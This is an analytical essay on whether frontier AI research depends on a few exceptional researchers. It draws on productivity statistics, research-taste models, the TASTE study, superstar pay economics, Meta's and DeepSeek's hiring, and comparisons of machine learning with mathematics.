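In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka proposed an "inverse square law" of scientific productivity, in which the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². Under this law, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) cites Kwiek and Roszka's earlier finding that over three decades the top 1 per cent of Polish scientists produced about 10 per cent of the country's publications, and the top 10 per cent about half. Kwiek had previously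 found that the top 10 per cent also produced about half of publications across 11 European countries.

In the records of 144,314 Polish scientists, the most productive tenth stood out almost entirely for how much they published in the most prestigious journals. This is partly a result of the method, which gives papers in those journals more weight when ranking scientists. Kwiek's surveys also found that top performers work longer hours and lean towards research over teaching, so some of the gap reflects time spent on research.

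Such gaps can also reinforce themselves. Merton, who studied multiple discovery, called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. He observed that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and that universities with a strong record get far more resources. A researcher with one early success finds it easier to get a good job and grants, which improve the chances of a second.

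A toy model shows how much inequality this could produce. Suppose all researchers have the same ability, but each one's chance of writing the field's next paper is proportional to the number they have already written plus one half. After many papers, the most prolific tenth will have written about 44 per cent of them, and the most prolific hundredth about 8 per cent. Those shares are close to the Polish figures. The one half is arbitrary, and replacing it with one would cut the shares to about 33 and 6 per cent.

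The model shows only that equal people could end up with such unequal records. Kwiek and Roszka cite a 1974 study by Paul Allison and John Stewart, which found that accumulated advantage explains part of the difference in scientists' productivity. Accumulated advantage can't easily explain differences among the youngest scientists, who have had little time to accumulate anything. Some sociologists attribute those differences to a "sacred spark", meaning that a few people are superb from the start. But early records are hard to interpret too. In a study of 100 prominent researchers, 95 per cent had at least one early advantage, such as a job at a leading university or a famous co-author. Those hired by leading universities may already have been exceptional, or may have become so because of the job.

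Even without luck, researchers' records wouldn't show how much they differ in ability, because small differences in skill can produce large differences in output. Epoch AI notes that if research requires several skills that multiply together, productivity will have a heavy-tailed, lognormal distribution. A researcher who is 30 per cent better than a typical colleague at each of five such skills will be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as productive.

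### A multiplier for taste

By coincidence, 3.7 is also the best-known estimate of how much researchers differ in taste. It comes from a model that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built to forecast the effect of AI systems taking over more and more AI research (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The model calculates a laboratory's research effort by multiplying its taste by the rate at which it can run experiments, which depends on its coders and compute. The gap in taste is the ratio of the best researchers' "value per selected experiment" to the median researcher's. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The distribution is lognormal, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

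This gap is smaller than it sounds. If taste followed that distribution, the top tenth of researchers would have about 20 per cent of the total and the top hundredth about 3 per cent. Taste would then be less concentrated than output is in many ordinary jobs, let alone in Polish science. But taste would matter more than these shares suggest if the researchers with the best taste also got the most compute, because the effects of taste and compute multiply.

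The evidence for the number is thin. The model's developers say that only some of its values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. To defend the shape of the curve, one of them cited a survey of 12 people and advised readers to take it "with a huge grain of salt". The answers implied that each standard deviation raises taste by about the same factor near the top as it does over the whole upper half. *AI 2027* had estimated the gap between a company's median and best researchers at a factor of about 3, but some of the same people made both estimates, so the agreement between the two adds little. The survey answers are also only impressions of how much better the best researchers are, and fame and luck may affect them as much as they affect citations.

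The number has the largest effect when forecasters extend it beyond human ability. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier version of the work, defined a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median, measured in doublings of skill. If the best human is 3.7 times as good as the median, this AI is about 3.7³, or 50, times as good as the median. That is roughly nine standard deviations above the median. A normal distribution would put only about one person in nine billion billion that high, so data on human researchers can't be used to test whether the curve continues that far. The result is also very sensitive to the starting number, since 3 would give 27 and 5 would give 125.

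One reader commented on the model that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. A developer replied that the simple curve is a good approximation near the human range, and that the full model also limits taste, which therefore grows more slowly at the extremes.

The same reader raised another objection, which matters more to whether a field depends on individuals. The model averages the taste of everyone doing the research. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, losing one researcher with a taste of 3.7 would lower the average by about a quarter of 1 per cent. But a few senior people usually decide what everyone else works on. If the best researcher chose all the experiments, the laboratory's taste would be 3.7 instead of the average of about 1.1, and replacing her with an average researcher could cut its progress by more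 than two-thirds. The developers said they had planned to replace the simple average but ran out of time.

So a taste gap of 3.7 is compatible with both views of the field. An individual researcher matters enormously if they direct everyone else's work, but hardly at all if people choose their own projects. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, and a good deputy would limit the damage from losing a director.

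### Whether experts recognise a good idea

A taste multiplier makes sense only if some ideas are better than others and skilled researchers can tell which. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether experienced researchers agree on which ideas are better. They wanted to test AI models' judgement, but first they had to find out how consistent the human judges were. They used only proposals for experiments in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems.

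Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 short proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged them. Four of the researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Each researcher then spent about an hour with a partner discussing proposals they had disagreed on, and revised their scores. To check the result, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people who had scored the same proposals but had not joined that discussion.

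Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68 per cent of the time on judgements in which a researcher claimed strong confidence. Both discussion and strong confidence were needed, since agreement was 49 per cent across all judgements after discussion and 59 per cent for confident judgements made before it. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not help either, so the conversations seem to have added something that the scores lacked.

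The improvement is based on a small number of judgements. Researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion, so the true rate of agreement could be ten points higher or lower than 68%. In a breakdown by researcher, one person made 30 of 58 strongly confident judgements. The researchers may have learned to recognise good proposals, or one confident person's views may have been fairly typical.

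Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They also capped how often any one proposal could appear, since a single proposal had featured in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83 per cent. Both figures describe easy cases, because Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls.

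Agreement can also be converted into a rough estimate of how often each judge is right. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and two judges make unrelated mistakes. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 53 per cent means each judge was right about 62 per cent of the time, and a rate of 77 per cent means each was right about 87 per cent of the time. These are probably overestimates, since researchers who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the popular ones would have worked.

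Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. In about 23 per cent, someone had misread the proposal or both people had found it confusing, which a conversation can easily fix. Another 9 per cent arose because one researcher didn't know about earlier work. But in 23 per cent the researchers expected different results, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and in 21 per cent they gave different weight to importance, ease and novelty. Two researchers with excellent taste could disagree in either of these last two ways, so a single ranking of researchers by taste may leave out a good deal.

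The same team had also tested its judgement in a real competition. In December 2025 it generated 40 research proposals with a language model and entered its two favourites in the selection meeting for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The team partly attributed results like this to the limits of reviewing under time pressure. The result is still discouraging for an employer trying to hire someone with taste, because people who had spent months thinking about proposals picked one that their colleagues ranked last.

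AI models did worse than the human researchers on the final test. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but did far worse on the remaining 18. Models seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

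If experts can barely tell in advance which ideas are good, employers have to judge researchers by results, and it takes many results to reveal a modest difference in skill. In Epoch AI's example, a superstar learns something from three large experiments in ten and a very good researcher from two. An employer who started with no opinion would need to see about 80 experiments, on average, before the odds favoured the superstar by ten to one. Few people have run that many large experiments by the time they apply for a job. If the success rates were 37 and 10 per cent, about nine experiments would be enough. Employers should therefore be able to spot very large differences in taste, provided they can work out whose idea each experiment was, but they are much more likely to mistake luck for skill when the differences are small.

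### Small gaps and very large salaries

Companies pay researchers as though they differ hugely in ability. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year and a superstar at a leading AI laboratory more than $30 million, over ten times what most of the superstar's colleagues earn. If pay were proportional to ability, the superstar would be hundreds of times better than the postdoc.

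The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 why this doesn't follow. In his account of superstars, small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people are a poor substitute for one better person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but he earned far more money and attention than the runner-up, and no number of slightly slower sprinters could have replaced him. Plumbers can serve only one customer at a time, so a slightly better plumber can't take over the whole market. American wage data fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

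AI research meets the first condition, since the same few models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users. Epoch AI thinks it also meets the second because compute is scarce, although several very good people together might still choose experiments better than one person alone.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one candidate to direct its experiments would get 2 per cent more out of that money than the next best. She is worth an extra $200 million a year. If the other candidate would accept $1 million, it would make sense for the laboratory to pay her up to $201 million. At that limit she would earn about 200 times as much as he would, although she is only 2 per cent better. A rival with a budget of $1 billion would gain only $20 million a year by hiring her, so she would probably go to the richer laboratory. The best-paid researchers therefore tend to work where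 there is the most compute, which makes it very hard to tell how much of a laboratory's success is due to them.

Rosen's argument doesn't prove that the differences in ability are small. Superstars would be paid very highly whether they were 2 per cent better or several times better, so their pay doesn't show how much better they are. Epoch AI adds other reasons for high pay. Some superstars manage teams, and companies that think they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning it.

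### Meta hires a team

In 2025 Meta spent heavily to try to regain its place at the front of the field. According to the Observer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was dissatisfied with the progress of Llama 4, the language model released that April. In June the company acquired 49 per cent of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, in a deal valued at $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta and now runs its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

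Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman was competing with Meta for the same people, so he isn't a neutral source. Wang has said it is wrong to assume that the researchers came only for the money, because most would also have done very well financially by staying. The $14.3 billion also bought Meta nearly half of a company, so it isn't the price of one executive.

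The new division produced a successor to Llama 4 about ten months after Wang arrived, Axios reported in April 2026 in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. By August, Baig and colleagues were including Muse Spark 1.1 in their tests of leading models. Meta had been unhappy with its own model, and within a year of hiring a group of well-known people it was releasing a competitive series, which is roughly what someone who believed in exceptional researchers would have predicted.

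Several other things changed at the same time, and the most important was probably compute. Wang listed a large amount of compute per researcher among Meta's attractions, along with streamlined teams and a willingness to support ambitious projects. Meta spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, far more than most employers of AI researchers can afford. If the new recruits did better work at Meta, it may have been because they could run more experiments. To find out whether talent or resources made the difference, Meta would have had to give the old team the same compute and freedom, then compare the models.

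Meta also benefited from the passage of time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months or so, then a year after Llama 4 the same team could have matched it with about a third as much compute just by keeping up with published methods. Meta also hired after a disappointment, and the model that follows an unusually poor one is often better whoever builds it, just as a student who does terribly in one exam usually does better in the next.

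The recruits may also have been valuable for what they remembered of their old employers' experiments. This knowledge would help Meta catch up with the leading laboratories even if the recruits had only average research taste. It would help much less in overtaking them, because that would require experiments the leaders had not yet run. Moving clearly into the lead would therefore have been much stronger evidence for the importance of talent than catching up would be, but Meta had not done so by the autumn of 2026.

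The laboratories that lost people to Meta provide a slightly cleaner test, since a company keeps its computers when a researcher leaves. Baig and colleagues, writing a year after the hiring began, describe Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The laboratories do not seem to have fallen behind, as they should have if the people who left had been essential. The departures may still have slowed them somewhat. Because most of their senior staff stayed, this is evidence against depending on any one researcher, but not against depending on a small group.

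Researchers have also kept changing employers. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that at least three people had resigned from the new division, two of them to return to OpenAI. Yann LeCun, one of the few who had kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, left Meta that year after more than a decade. He later described Wang as "young" and "inexperienced", though the two have since apparently made up. LeCun's career also shows that employing an exceptional researcher is not always enough. He was at Meta while the company built Llama 4, but he mostly worked on other kinds of AI, so his judgement about language models had little chance to help or hurt that model.

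Luke Metz's career illustrates how quickly researchers now move between labs. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that he left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta that August. A researcher who works for three competitors in two years takes some know-how to each one. This makes individuals less important to the field, even when each employer badly wants to keep them.

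### DeepSeek's young graduates

DeepSeek, by its founder's account, did almost the opposite of Meta. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng said there were no mysterious geniuses behind the company's latest model. He described the staff as mostly recent graduates of top Chinese universities, along with doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 within months of that interview.

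Liang's account suggests that a laboratory doesn't need people who have already built a leading model. It is weaker evidence that talent is unimportant, since graduates of China's top universities have come through one of the most competitive selection systems in the world. The applicants were young and unknown but not average, and DeepSeek could choose among thousands of them. Liang also has reasons to tell the story this way, because it flatters his staff and encourages other graduates to apply.

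One of Liang's own examples does not fully fit either view. DeepSeek's models store their working memory in a compressed form, using a technique called multi-head latent attention that made them much cheaper to run. According to Liang, the technique began as one young researcher's personal interest, and the company then formed a team that took several months to make it work. The insight apparently came from an individual, as the exceptional-researcher view would predict, but no rival could have tried to hire that person for $100 million, because nobody outside the company knew who it was. If such people are common among good graduates, the field can replace almost any of its current leading researchers, though any laboratory may struggle to identify the next one.

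Meta hired researchers for their experience and DeepSeek for their promise, and both produced strong models some months after the leaders had shown what was possible. Getting close to the frontier evidently doesn't require one particular group of people. Neither company has clearly overtaken the leaders, so their histories are much weaker evidence about who is needed to advance the frontier.

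## Whether machine learning is a shallower field than mathematics

DeepSeek's success with recent graduates may mean that machine learning is a shallow field, one that doesn't take long to learn. People often contrast it with mathematics, which may take a student most of a decade to learn. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison directly.

Depth has at least four parts that researchers can measure, though only roughly:

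- The length of the prerequisite chain, or how many years of study separate a beginner from a first contribution.
- The separation between specialisms, or how hard it is for an expert in one part of the field to work in another.
- The way people check ideas, which may be by experiment or by a proof that other experts have to follow.
- The speed at which old knowledge loses its value. If it stays useful, it piles up, and each generation has more to learn than the last.

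A field can be shallow in one sense but not in another. Its experts might hardly understand one another's work, while a newcomer might still be able to test an idea in an afternoon.

### Years of study

Mathematicians build on one another's results in unusually long chains. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year for his work on the André–Oort conjecture, a statement about special points on certain geometric spaces. His 2015 proof of a central case followed a strategy that Jonathan Pila and Umberto Zannier had devised, borrowed tools from mathematical logic, and relied on a formula that two other groups had just proved. A student needs several years of graduate training to follow every step.

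The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the burden of knowledge. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, looked for it in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, using birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and lone inventors became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to switch technological fields between patents. Inventors were studying for longer, learning a narrower area and relying more on colleagues.

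A later start can shorten a career. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) reports that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their best-known work rose by six years over the 20th century. They did not make up for starting later by producing more after early middle age.

Mathematicians show much the same trends. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading journals over 64 years. On average, researchers grew older before their first article in one of those journals, single-author articles cited more earlier work, and articles had more co-authors. These trends are consistent with a growing burden of knowledge but don't prove it, because more competition for the same pages could also make mathematicians older by the time a leading journal accepts an article, even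 if there were no more to learn.

Jones also compared fields by the depth of their patents, which he measured as the logarithm of the number of patents each one cited directly or indirectly. Teams were larger in deeper fields. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But unexpectedly, inventors' average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technological categories, including X-rays and furniture. An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with first-time inventors being at most about 0.1 years older.

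His explanation is that people choose their field. In his model, the cost of an inventor's education is

E = (b × D)^ε

where D is the depth of the field, b is the breadth of the part that the inventor learns, and ε is a positive constant. If one field offered a better income for the same amount of study, people would crowd into it until the advantage disappeared. Inventors in every field therefore end up doing about the same amount of study, which makes b × D the same everywhere. If drugs are twice as deep as toys, a drug researcher studies for as long as a toy designer, masters half as much of the field, and needs colleagues who know the rest.

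The youth of DeepSeek's staff is weak evidence that machine learning is shallow because, according to Jones, people start work in deep and shallow fields at about the same age. A newcomer who needed very little study and no expert colleagues to contribute would be better evidence.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a single contestant devised most of the improvements that brought the record down again in the second half of 2025, after months without progress. That person had been studying language models for about six months, outside a job unrelated to AI and with no teachers or colleagues in the field.

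One of the newcomer's improvements came from noticing that parts of a Transformer's attention mechanism often learn only to look at the previous word, which takes more computation than such a simple task needs. The contestant added a shortcut that mixes a little of the previous word's internal representation directly into the current one's, and let the model learn how much to mix in. The learned amount averaged about 7 per cent. Finding this improvement took some knowledge of how attention works and a habit of looking closely at what a trained model was doing, but not years of studying theory.

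The contestant considered the changes fairly superficial and assumed that the leading laboratories were far ahead. Other people had also spent more than a year improving the program, so the contestant started from a very good version. And one success is weak evidence of a typical beginner's chances, since nobody has counted the newcomers who tried and gave up. It does show that very little study can be enough to make an improvement, at least for small models, whereas a person with six months of spare-time study is very unlikely to improve on Tsimerman's proof.

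### Moving between specialisms

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists an unusual chance to see how separate the branches of mathematics are. Soviet mathematicians had been largely cut off from the West and were much stronger in some branches than in others. More than 1,000 emigrated after the collapse, about 30 per cent of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the emigrants to those whose research did not.

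The Americans with the most overlap became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper. The harm was concentrated among them, which suggests that moving to a less crowded branch was hard. Otherwise the competition would have spread across the whole profession and hurt nobody very much. However, some of the Americans may have stayed in their branch because their employers had hired them to work in a particular area.

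Borjas and Doran also found that the output of the some 300 highly trained Soviet mathematicians who arrived roughly replaced what the Americans lost, with no sign that the total had grown much. Universities had limited jobs, and journals had limited pages. If those limits, rather than a shortage of able mathematicians, held output down, losing a few of them might have made equally little difference to the total, though the total doesn't show which theorems people proved.

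Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used the same event to study knowledge instead of jobs. The collapse suddenly gave Western mathematicians a large body of work they had not been able to read. In the branches where Soviet mathematicians had been strong, teams grew more than in other branches, and scholars cited more Soviet work and became more specialised. This is what Jones's model predicts when D rises and people don't study longer.

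Machine learning has specialisms too, such as vision, language and robotics, but ideas cross between them quickly. Residual connections passed from image recognition to the Transformer in eighteen months, and by 2020 researchers were using Transformers to recognise images. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, extracted the main topics from papers at the field's three leading conferences and found that they grew steadily more alike between 2013 and 2022. In the 2010s, one person could probably still understand most of the important ideas in deep learning.

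By Jones's reasoning, machine learning's big teams are a sign of a deep field. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and the reports on recent large models list hundreds. But the size of these teams may have more to do with the amount of work. Someone has to collect the data, write the software and keep the computers running, and a large project can need 200 people without any of them needing long training. The lists of names don't show how many contributors could have done one another's jobs.

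### Experiments and proofs

Amateurs can still contribute to some parts of mathematics. In 2022 David Smith, a retired printing technician in Yorkshire, found a 13-sided shape that can cover an infinite flat surface, but only in a pattern that never repeats. Mathematicians had hoped for decades to find a single tile that did this. Smith tried out shapes and cut them from card. He suspected what he had found, but needed three people with much more mathematical training to help him prove it.

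The speedrun newcomer didn't need anyone else to find out whether an idea worked. In machine learning, a person can test an idea by running it, without being able to explain why it works. This is probably the main reason the field is accessible. Someone who would take years to understand every part of a model can still change one part and see how the loss changes.

Proofs are harder to check than machine learning results, even for experts. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could verify, which took until 2014.

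Experiments have this advantage only while they are cheap and informative. A three-minute training run costs a few dollars, but testing a method whose benefit grows with scale may take a run that costs millions. Checking a new proof takes only a few competent readers.

### How long knowledge keeps its value

A correct theorem stays correct, so mathematicians still use results from the 19th century, and students have to learn many of them before reaching anything recent. Large parts of machine learning can become obsolete within a few years, as many older image recognition methods did after AlexNet. This is hard on the people who spent years learning those methods, but newcomers can skip them.

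Bao and Li studied how experienced researchers coped with the rise of deep learning. They followed 5,359 people who had published at the conferences NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, and who had on average been active for more than a decade when deep learning began to take over. For each year up to 2022, they scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the text of the person's new papers with that of their earlier ones. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations, also from 0 to 100, against other papers from the same conference and year. They then estimated how impact varied with persistence, allowing for the number and standing of co-authors and for lasting differences between researchers.

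After 2013, each extra 10 points of persistence was associated with a loss of about 1.8 points of impact. A researcher with a persistence score of 75 would rank about 9 points lower on impact than one with a score of 25, although persistent researchers published slightly more papers. Impact improved most when new work overlapped with old work by 25 to 50 per cent, and a complete change of subject did less well. Old knowledge apparently kept some value, and experienced researchers could learn the new methods without starting again.

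The effect is small, and the model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in impact. The estimate covers only 2,739 of the researchers, partly because a person needs papers in more than one year to have a persistence score. Researchers dropped out of the data if their knowledge became so outdated that these conferences stopped accepting their work, so the true penalty may be larger. Bao and Li also report that researchers with high impact in one year tended to have lower impact in the next, and suggest that deep learning redistributed influence. But an exceptionally good year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, even when the field doesn't change.

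Citations are another measure. In 2023 Janvijay Singh and colleagues reported that about 62 per cent of the papers cited in language-processing research were less than five years old and about 17 per cent were more than ten. A 2008 report for the International Mathematical Union found that about 90 per cent of citations in mathematics fall outside the two years before publication. The two figures cover different periods, but machine learning researchers cite much newer work.

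Growth alone could explain most of this difference, even if their knowledge doesn't go out of date faster. Suppose the number of papers in a field doubles every four years, and researchers cite every existing paper with equal probability. Then 58 per cent of their citations will go to papers less than five years old, because most papers are new. If a field grows by 3 per cent a year, only 14 per cent will, and about 94 per cent will go to papers more than two years old. These figures are close to the real ones for language processing and mathematics. The Bao and Li study is better evidence that old knowledge lost value.

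### Whether a deep field needs rarer people

Even if machine learning is shallower than mathematics, it may not need less talent. A 2020 study by the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule covered about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations later in life. A problem is worth seven points, so the differences for each extra problem solved were about 20 and 36 per cent.

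Exceptional teenagers evidently become more productive mathematicians on average. Agarwal and Gaule also argue that these teenagers' ability to create new ideas is irreplaceable. The scores can't show that, because a medallist could publish far more than other mathematicians while proving theorems that someone else would have proved soon afterwards. Their data also show that ability wasn't enough, since contestants from poor countries published about a third fewer mathematical papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores.

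Terence Tao, who won an Olympiad gold medal at 13 and later a Fields Medal, has argued on his blog that people don't need to be geniuses to do mathematics, but do need reasonable intelligence, hard work, and a good knowledge of their own area and some others. He notes that even the most spectacular results, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, build on decades of work by many people. He adds that there are far more interesting problems than the best mathematicians can cover, and that the best mathematicians all have weaknesses, so someone less brilliant with the right tools can find what they have missed.

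Tao's view is compatible with the Olympiad study, because he claims that ordinary mathematicians make useful contributions, not that everyone contributes equally. If medallists made up 5 per cent of mathematicians and each produced five times as much as anyone else, they would still account for only about a fifth of the total. Tao's argument is weaker for the hardest problems, where he describes a great deal of earlier work but also a person who took the last step. He says that mathematics is not a sport, but some leading mathematicians treat it rather like one. According to Quanta Magazine, Tsimerman loves to solve hard problems and to be the first to do so, which presumably means he has rivals who would otherwise solve them.

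A deep field can depend on particular people even if none of them is a genius. Tao has remarked that there are more problems than people. A mathematician of ordinary ability may therefore be very hard to replace for a decade, because nobody else has spent years learning the same area, whereas a brilliant machine learning researcher may be easy to replace, because thousands of people understand the same few methods and are trying to improve the same scores.

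### Where machine learning is deep

Some parts of machine learning take a long time to learn. Learning theory, the mathematical study of why training works, draws on probability, geometry and other branches of mathematics. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* argues that mathematics is as relevant to the field as ever, and that pure subjects such as topology are becoming useful. One of its examples is symmetry. If someone rotates a photograph by 45 degrees, a program that outlines objects should produce the same outlines, rotated by 45 degrees. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, describes all the linear operations that have this property, and a designer who has learned group theory can build the property into a network.

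Theory seems to be a deep specialism within machine learning that most of the field can do without. The Gradient acknowledges that carefully designed mathematical architectures have brought only marginal improvements, while large increases in scale have brought remarkable new abilities. Researchers usually teach image models to handle rotation by training them on more pictures, including rotated ones. DeepMind made a similar choice with AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The 2021 version had a component that respected rotation by design, and its 2024 successor replaced this with a simpler one that learns from randomly rotated examples. There are exceptions, such as the optimizer Muon, which depended on a theorist's draft and a method from 1933. The discoverers of the variational autoencoder's reparameterization trick were also all specialists in the same branch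 of statistics.

Programming the chips is also difficult, and harder to avoid. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, and programmed them in a language only a step above the chip's own instructions. On a smaller scale, a speedrun contestant sped up a step of Muon by writing special chip code for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so the code calculates only half of the entries and copies the rest. Many people know about this symmetry, but far fewer can write code that uses it without losing more time than it saves. Once someone has written the code, though, everyone else can use it without understanding it, as contestants did with FlexAttention.

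The largest training runs depend on knowledge that people rarely write down. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Engineers have to recognise failing hardware, judge whether a sudden rise in the loss will correct itself, and decide whether to go back to an earlier version of the model. They learn this mostly from previous runs and the people who managed them.

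I doubt that this know-how is deep in the way number theory is. It is more a long list of lessons than a chain in which each one depends on the last, and a capable engineer could probably learn most of it in a couple of years. But only a handful of companies train models of that size, so only their staff can learn it. As a result, few people in the field can take the next step, much as if the subject were deep.

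### AI results in mathematics

Mathematics is deep for people, and AI systems have recently become very good at it. In July 2025 Epoch AI released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, which then had 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. The best score at launch was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

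The scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best system of July 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the others, so the errors explain very little of the rise.

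Fourteen months is too short for a person to learn several distant branches of mathematics, but a language model's training covers a large share of the published work in all of them. Long chains of prerequisites and the difficulty of moving between specialisms hold people back because each person has to learn everything afresh in a limited career. Developers pay to train a model once and can then run any number of copies. Problems with answers that a computer can check also suit reinforcement learning, since the developer can reward correct answers automatically. A field can therefore be deep for people without being especially difficult for machines.

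A test is easier than research in some ways, because someone has already chosen each problem and worked out the answer. OpenAI has since gone beyond tests. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), published on 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts by a model that is not yet public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI says that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to judge which results matter, and checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the theorem is important.

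Formal proofs also make checking in mathematics more like checking in the speedrun. The referees of Hales's proof spent four years on it and were still not quite sure, whereas a computer can check a Lean proof without a referee. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, which takes knowledge of the subject but far less work than following the whole proof.

Machine learning may turn out to be a harder field than mathematics for AI systems, even if it is easier for people to enter. In a field where newcomers can contribute after six months, a system that has read everything gains less of an advantage from its reading. A researcher, human or AI, still has to decide which experiments are worth the compute and interpret the results, and can't learn the result of a large training run that nobody has done by reading more papers. AI agents have so far been less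 successful at open-ended machine learning research than at mathematical problems with definite answers.

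## What each view implies for pooling the expertise of many people

If thousands of people know enough to contribute to machine learning, a large group of them might be able to do the work of one exceptional researcher, depending on how their contributions combine.

In additive work, every contribution adds to the total. A hundred people can label a hundred times as many photographs as one person. They can also divide up the work of cleaning web text, fixing bugs and much of the tuning of settings, although the gains from separate tweaks partly overlap. Mathematics has additive work too. Some theorems split into thousands of cases that different people can check, and volunteers lend their computers to the search for very large prime numbers.

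In best-only work, only one contribution counts. If 50 people each propose an optimizer, a laboratory will train its model with the best one. A mathematician needs only one counterexample to refute a conjecture, and finding 40 more adds little.

In chained work, whoever takes the next step has to understand the steps before it. If a proof depends on two unfamiliar theories, and one person understands only the first and a colleague only the second, neither may see that the theories fit together. Finding out why a very large machine learning training run has gone wrong can be similar when the cause involves the data, the architecture and the chips at once.

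Most projects mix all of these, and much of the disagreement about individual insight is about the proportions. Locomotives, Hanson's example, improved mainly through additive work. Yudkowsky's ten missing insights would be best-only or chained, which is why he thought most of a large organisation's staff would have little to do.

### The best of a thousand ideas

A crowd can make up for lower average quality by having more ideas, and when only the best idea counts, we can calculate how many more it needs. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51 and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24. Each tenfold increase helps less than the one before.

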